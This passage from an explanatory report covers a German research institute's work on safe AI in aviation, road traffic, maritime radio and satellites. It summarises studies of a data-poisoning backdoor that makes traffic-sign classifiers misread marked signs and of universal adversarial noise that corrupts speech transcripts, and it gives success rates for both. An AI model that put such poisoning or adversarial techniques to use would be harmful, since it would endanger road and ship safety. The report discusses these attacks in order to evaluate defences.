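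The large size is partly due to the file format, which uses about 280 bytes for each VCAS exception when 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues kept the format because it is easy to audit. They estimate that a compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the plain list, although packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to 17 MiB.

The case for using a network is stronger at full scale, where the table is much larger. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering all speeds and the full range of distances would take 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the table that HCAS assigns to one network, over 20,000 times the current number. For ACAS Xa they estimate 130 million, about 32 times as many as in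 VCAS.

If the full ACAS Xu table also had 40 parts, a plain list would take 48 GB. Networks that were still right at 99.65% of the points would leave 168 million exceptions. Each exception would take 21 bytes in the compact format, because there are two more inputs to store. The total would be 3.5 GB, about seven times the memory of the flight computer. Numbering the grid points instead of storing their coordinates could reduce this to roughly 0.8 GB. These figures assume that networks would do as well on the larger table, which nobody has tried. Christensen and colleagues say that their sizes demonstrate a method and are not an estimate for a certified ACAS X.

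### What "100% correct" covers

The guarantee applies at the grid points, and aircraft are rarely exactly on one. The HCAS grid has bearings every 9 degrees, and its three largest distances are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The Safety Net treats an intruder at 43,000 feet as if it were at 40,000. Rounding the bearing by 4.5 degrees at 40,000 feet moves the intruder about 3,100 feet sideways. The original ACAS X would interpolate between grid points, so the two systems can give different advice there even though they agree at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues call this a deliberate deviation and leave a guarantee for the space between grid points to future work. The 2021 design from Toulouse offers more in this respect.

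The guarantee also means only that the Safety Net agrees with the table, so it will reproduce any error the table contains. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked all 648 billion situations stored in an earlier version of the ACAS X tables, which took eight days on a computer cluster. Depending on how they modelled the pilot's reactions, they found between 32 million and 899 million situations in which no later advisory was certain to correct the table's advice, although different initial advice would have been provably safe.

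Many of these may be harmless, since the test was cautious and could reject safe advice. But some of the table's advice was plainly bad. In one example, the aircraft would have passed the intruder safely by continuing to climb, but the table's advice was not to climb. Unless a later advisory changed this, the two aircraft would have nearly collided. The ACAS X developers had found the same fault in simulations and were correcting it.

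Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, so checking it is a separate job. This division is normal in aviation, where one group validates the requirements and another shows that the product meets them. "100% correct" therefore describes only the compression, and the safety of the advice depends on the table.

### Proving properties of the network

Formal verification can at least partly address both gaps. It proves mathematically that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a region, including those between grid points. One such rule for ACAS Xu is that the network must order a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten properties of the first ACAS Xu networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size.

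A rule about one decision can't guarantee that aircraft won't collide, because a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft move between them. Julian and Kochenderfer published HCAS and VCAS in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They included this motion in their analysis and verified that the networks of both systems are safe under the paper's assumptions.

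The larger ACAS Xu networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every possible near-collision and calculated backwards which earlier situations could have led to it. To make this feasible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. They also made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flew straight ahead. Even so, they usually found a near-collision within a minute, and near-collisions also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into the intruder's path.

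Random testing would probably have missed much of this. When Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, they found about 17 near-collisions per batch for aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, most batches contained none. In another of their cases, the likely cause was the jump in the intruder's bearing from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump also causes many of the HCAS errors, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

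Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their method works on any component that rounds its inputs, whatever is inside it. A Safety Net rounds its inputs, so the same kind of analysis could show whether following its advice prevents collisions. Christensen and colleagues do not report such an analysis, which would be a natural next step and arguably more informative than another search for the best number of layers.

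Other researchers build safety rules into the network itself. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a network for VCAS that cannot issue an advisory its rules forbid, with no loss of accuracy in the tests. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports a similar guarantee for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. These methods protect only against errors that someone has written a rule for. A Safety Net needs a complete table of answers instead of such rules, and few other tasks have one.

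### The argument for certification

EASA's guidance sets objectives for developers, and Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net fully or partly meets eleven of them. They consider three especially important:

- **LM-04** asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. A Safety Net has no new grid points to meet, so they put the difference at zero.
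- **LM-10** asks the developer to verify the trained network against its requirements. If the table is the requirement, running every grid point does this completely.
- **IMP-11** asks for the same verification once the network is part of the finished AI component.

The argument for LM-10 is strong as long as EASA accepts the table as the requirement. For LM-04, EASA would also have to accept the rounding, since the inputs in flight are not grid points. IMP-11 needs more work because the published results come from a workstation. Another processor may round its calculations slightly differently, which could change the network's output where two advisories are almost tied and make the list of exceptions out of date. A manufacturer would have to rerun all the grid points on the flight computer.

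In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance that would split LM-04 in two. Developers would have to give a limit in advance and verify it after training. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net satisfies the check after training, but concede that the limits available in advance are still too loose for large networks.

All of this is the researchers' own reading of the guidance, and EASA has not certified the system. The same is true of the earlier design from Toulouse. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based their certification argument for ACAS Xu on a draft industry standard and warned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

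## Testing and protecting AI in traffic and critical infrastructure

Developers of systems that process camera images or radio speech have no complete table of right answers, so they can't use a Safety Net. They have to monitor the system while it runs and expect that somebody will try to deceive it. They also need training data that other organisations often refuse to release.

### Detecting when a vehicle leaves its ODD

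Fog can put a camera system outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the AI is meant to work safely. Since the main network's output does not reveal its errors, a separate monitor can check the conditions instead. It estimates fog density from the image and raises an alarm if the fog is too dense, regardless of the main network's output.

DLR's work on this started in aviation. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) deals with air taxis, which will need machine learning for tasks such as vision. *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive* (Jünger, Torens et al., 2025) tests whether a fog detector for drones can also work in cars. The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to create new images with different fog densities and surroundings, then retrained the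 detector on them. They report that the transfer succeeded.

Starting in a simulator is convenient because the developer sets the fog density and therefore knows the right answer for every image. Real fog is patchier and comes with headlight glare and water on the lens, so the detector would have to work well on recordings from real roads before anyone relied on it. The detector also learns from data, so its developers face the coverage problem again, although detecting fog is easier than detecting pedestrians.

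The vehicle could respond to the alarm by pulling over and stopping, but it would be of little use if it stopped in every patch of fog. In 2024, Mut, a researcher at the institute, presented an "adaptive ODD", which is meant to handle violated safety conditions while keeping the system available. This is attractive for operators, but they would need safety evidence for every adaptation they allow.

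### A language model for air traffic controllers

The institute has studied how an air traffic controller can direct automated software. Two controllers normally share each sector of airspace. Because traffic is forecast to increase greatly, researchers are looking at whether one controller could manage a sector with the help of software. In workshops, controllers said an important task to support was conflict resolution, which means changing flight paths that would bring aircraft too close together.

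Programs that calculate such changes already exist, but they optimise a fixed goal, while controllers' preferences change with the situation. Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, therefore added a language model after the calculation:

1. The conflict-resolution program produces a list of possible solutions.
2. The controller states rules in ordinary language, for example to prefer turns over changes of altitude.
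3. The language model removes the solutions that break the rules.
4. It ranks the remaining solutions by how well they fit.

They tested this on artificial rules and solutions in several deliberately simple scenarios. The model succeeded in most cases, but its failures exposed limitations that future developers will have to consider. In 2026, Berro, Stefani and Christensen released a prototype, described in *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*, that picks the solution closest to a controller's instruction. It runs in a simulated control environment and is meant for experiments.

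The division of labour is sensible. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a study from outside the institute, notes that safety guarantees still hold if a language model may only filter or rank solutions. If every solution on the list keeps the aircraft apart, even a bad choice will. But a controller's rule may contain safety information that the program lacks, such as the position of a thunderstorm. If the model overlooks that rule, the aircraft will stay apart, but one may fly into the storm. Success "in most cases" is not enough for such rules, so an ordinary program or the controller would have to check that they are followed.

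### Traffic signs and manipulated training data

A fog monitor offers little protection against attackers, who can also strike in clear weather. *The Image Scaling Attack* (Reif, Stolz and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone manipulates the training images of a traffic sign classifier. The manipulation is practically invisible in the full-size image and appears only in the smaller version that the classifier receives. The classifier learns to misidentify any sign that carries a certain mark.

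The researchers used a public collection of more than 50,000 German traffic sign images, covering 43 kinds of sign. In the two main experiments, the attacker wanted the network to read marked signs as one particular sign.

| Training data | Correct on ordinary test images | Marked signs read as the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Not manipulated | 97.14% | 3.31% |
| 5% of images manipulated, with false labels | 97.08% | 99.03% |
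| About 1% manipulated, with correct labels | 95.66% | 93.46% |

The 3.31% in the first row is no cause for concern, since the attacker's chosen sign makes up about that share of the test images. In the more worrying second row, the manipulated network makes only about eight more errors than the clean one on the 12,630 ordinary test images. A developer could pass every coverage check on the test data and still miss the fault, because the mark doesn't occur in that data. In the third row, even someone who compares each image with its label would find nothing wrong.

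Reif and colleagues also put stickers on real signs. The network misread signs with the right sticker in different light and from different angles, while stickers of other colours had no effect. The researchers do not say how many signs or photographs they used, so it is hard to judge how reliably the attack would work in traffic. An attacker would need access to the training data, most likely through data suppliers or public data sets.

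The defence they examined is frequency analysis, which looks for regular patterns that the manipulation leaves in an image. It detected the manipulated images, but low-quality images and images that had only been shrunk showed similar patterns. Image collections contain many such images, so a developer can treat a detection only as a reason to look more closely. The experiments used the simplest method of shrinking images. Smoother methods make the attack require more computation, but they don't make it impossible.

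### Noise on maritime radio

Ships communicate by radio using standard English phrases that the International Maritime Organization introduced in 2001 to prevent misunderstandings. Speech recognition software could transcribe the radio messages, and a language model could then pick out the details of an emergency. An error in the transcript would carry over into every later step.

In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single piece of noise could spoil the transcripts of many recordings. On clean recordings of ordinary English, the speech recognition model Wav2Vec 2.0 got 7.1% of words wrong, and random noise made little difference. Noise designed to cause errors raised this to 31% on average when its energy was limited to 30% of the speech's, and to 51% when the limit was 50%. OpenAI's Whisper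 was more robust but still made more errors than on clean recordings. Noise designed for one model also worked on the other to some extent, so keeping a model secret is weak protection.

Nineteen volunteers listened to eight recordings that Wav2Vec had badly mistranscribed and made far fewer errors than the software. A ship's officer might therefore hear a message with some static, which is normal on marine radio, and have no reason to suspect that the software has transcribed it as nonsense.

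Both models did worse on the maritime phrases than on ordinary English. The phrases are standardized to help people understand each other, but they also resemble each other, so an attacker can disrupt more of them with the same noise. However, the maritime recordings were synthetic, and the researchers added the noise on a computer instead of broadcasting it over a real radio channel.

As a defence, Reif and colleagues trained a small network to recognise manipulated messages from the transcript alone. It classified 85.75% of cases correctly and detected 77% of the manipulated transcripts. Of the transcripts it flagged, 93% were manipulated. These figures fit a test set in which half the transcripts were manipulated and the network wrongly flagged about 5.7% of the clean ones.

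Attacks on a real channel would be much rarer. If one message in a thousand were manipulated, the detector would raise about 74 false alarms for each correct one. It could still usefully prompt an officer to listen again. Many of the transcripts it missed had probably changed very little, so it may do better on the errors that matter. The researchers argue that an attacker who knew about the detector would find it hard to evade, but they did not test this.

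Both attack studies grew out of Aliza Reif's student work at Radboud University in Nijmegen. DLR lists an earlier student report on the traffic signs and a master's thesis on the radio attack, so much of the institute's published evidence on attacks comes from one researcher's projects.

### Using data without collecting them

Copies of recorded journeys may reveal a company's trade secrets or where a driver lives. With compute-to-data, a car maker instead sends its analysis program to the owner of the data, who runs it and returns only the result.

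At the institute's opening in 2022, DLR demonstrated this with a vehicle that collected data as it drove. Algorithms evaluated the data, and the results were available through Gaia-X, a European initiative for decentralised data sharing, while the sensitive data stayed in the vehicle. The owner still has to check what the program does, because a result can reveal the data behind it, as an "average" over a single journey would.

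Federated learning applies a similar idea to training a neural network. Each participant receives a copy of the network, trains it on its own data and sends back the changed numbers. A server combines them, usually by an average weighted by the amount of data, and sends out the new network for another round. For example, if one company has 100 journeys and arrives at 0.2 for one of these numbers, and another has 300 journeys and arrives at 0.6, the new value is (100 · 0.2 + 300 · 0.6) / 400 = 0.5.

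The changed numbers can still reveal something about the training data, so federated learning needs further protection if the data are very sensitive. Federated learning also makes the traffic sign attack harder to prevent, because only the owner of the images can inspect them and the other participants have to trust that nobody has manipulated them.

In 2024, the institute released a Federated Learning Demonstrator, software that lets developers try out federated learning. It has a user interface and an example based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that contains no confidential data.

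### Satellite collisions and encrypted orbits

Satellite operators need each other's data to avoid collisions, but many regard their orbits as proprietary or strategic, according to *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025). *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the current practice, in which a US Space Force unit tracks more than 40,000 objects and sends warnings three times a day. An operator can recalculate the collision risk with exact data for its own satellite, but it has only observations of the other satellite and doesn't know whether that one is about to manoeuvre.

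Lage and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute's Sankt Augustin site, tested whether a server could calculate the risk from encrypted data. The usual calculation treats the satellites as spheres whose positions are uncertain. It adds the two radii to get a single radius r and combines the two uncertainties. Since most close encounters in low orbit last only seconds, it treats the flight paths as straight lines and looks at the plane perpendicular to the relative motion. If σx and σz are the standard deviations of the position in that plane, the collision probability is:

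P = 1 / (2π · σx · σz) · ∬ exp(−½ · [(x/σx)² + (z/σz)²]) dx dz

The integral covers a disc of radius r and has no exact formula, so a computer adds up the function's values at many points. With r = 5 m, σx = 50 m and σz = 25 m, the probability is about 1%.

The encrypted version has four steps:

1. Two operators jointly create a public key, and each keeps one share of the matching secret key.
2. Each operator encrypts its data with the public key and sends them to the server.
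3. The server calculates with the encrypted numbers, without being able to read them.
4. The operators decrypt the result together. Neither can decrypt anything alone.

The third step relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which preserves addition and multiplication:

Enc(x) + Enc(y) = Enc(x + y) and Enc(x) · Enc(y) = Enc(x · y)

Every encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows with each operation, especially multiplication. The server has to run a slow refresh called bootstrapping before the noise makes the result unreadable. It also has to build functions such as the exponential and the cosine out of additions and multiplications.

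| Calculation on encrypted data | Time |
|---|---|
| Adding up 480 function values prepared in advance | 0.16 s |
| The same sum, with settings that allow multiplication | 213 s |
| Calculating a single function value | 449 s |

The first version is fast enough, but it needs stored tables of function values for many uncertainties. The server would have to find the right table without being able to read the numbers, and Lage and colleagues assumed that it could. Calculating the values on demand avoids the tables, but calculating 480 values one after another would take about two and a half days. Parallel processing would shorten this but reduce accuracy somewhat. Even the most accurate single value had nearly 90 times the error of the method operators use today.

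The errors published for the fast version are also too low. Lage and colleagues report an error of less than a millionth of a percent for the 480 values. But they moved around the disc in steps of 0.5 radians, and the 480 values correspond to exactly 12 steps, which cover only 6 of the 6.28 radians in a full circle. The sum therefore leaves out about 4.5% of the disc and roughly the same share of the probability. A step that divides the circle evenly would easily fix this.

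A more serious simplification is that the predicted paths meet exactly, with a miss distance of zero. In a real warning, the miss distance is one of the main factors that determine the risk. Lage and colleagues conclude that their scheme cannot yet meet all operational requirements at once, though they expect faster encryption to help.

### What has reached practical use

The institute coordinated Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility, a family of projects that was closer to industry. More than 80 participants from research and business worked on services for exchanging data between vehicle users, service providers, manufacturers and suppliers. They aimed to build data spaces, in which organisations share data under agreed rules without giving up control of it. The institute also took part in Catena-X, a similar effort by the car industry to set up a common worldwide system for exchanging data.

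Catena-X has been in commercial operation since 2023, which makes it the clearest example here of a system that companies use. A large consortium developed it, however, so its success is only weak evidence of the institute's own contribution.

Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility has mostly produced reports, prototypes and contributions to later work. One of its projects, PLC-AAD, dealt with automated vehicles from production to after-sales service, including their approval, and published its final report in 2025. According to DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring*, researchers in PLC-AAD and two other projects further developed prototypes for monitoring driving situations and shared their findings on describing ODDs with the standards group ASAM OpenODD.

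Other projects cover similar subjects. DLR's *Bilder Projekte EN*, a page on the institute's website, lists Rob AI (Rob-KI) on the robustness of AI systems, For-KI on AI forensics and PEKI on privacy-preserving AI. Forensics here presumably means investigating why a system failed or whether someone attacked it, for example after it misreads a traffic sign. The list also includes Safe AI Engineering, whose name suggests a focus on the development process.

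The institute has published much less on energy supply. DLR lists a 2024 conference paper on protecting critical infrastructure with AI and digital twins, which are computer models of real installations. It also lists a comparison of methods for forecasting household energy demand. Better forecasts help a grid operator plan, but they don't protect the grid from an attack or show that an AI system controlling it is safe.
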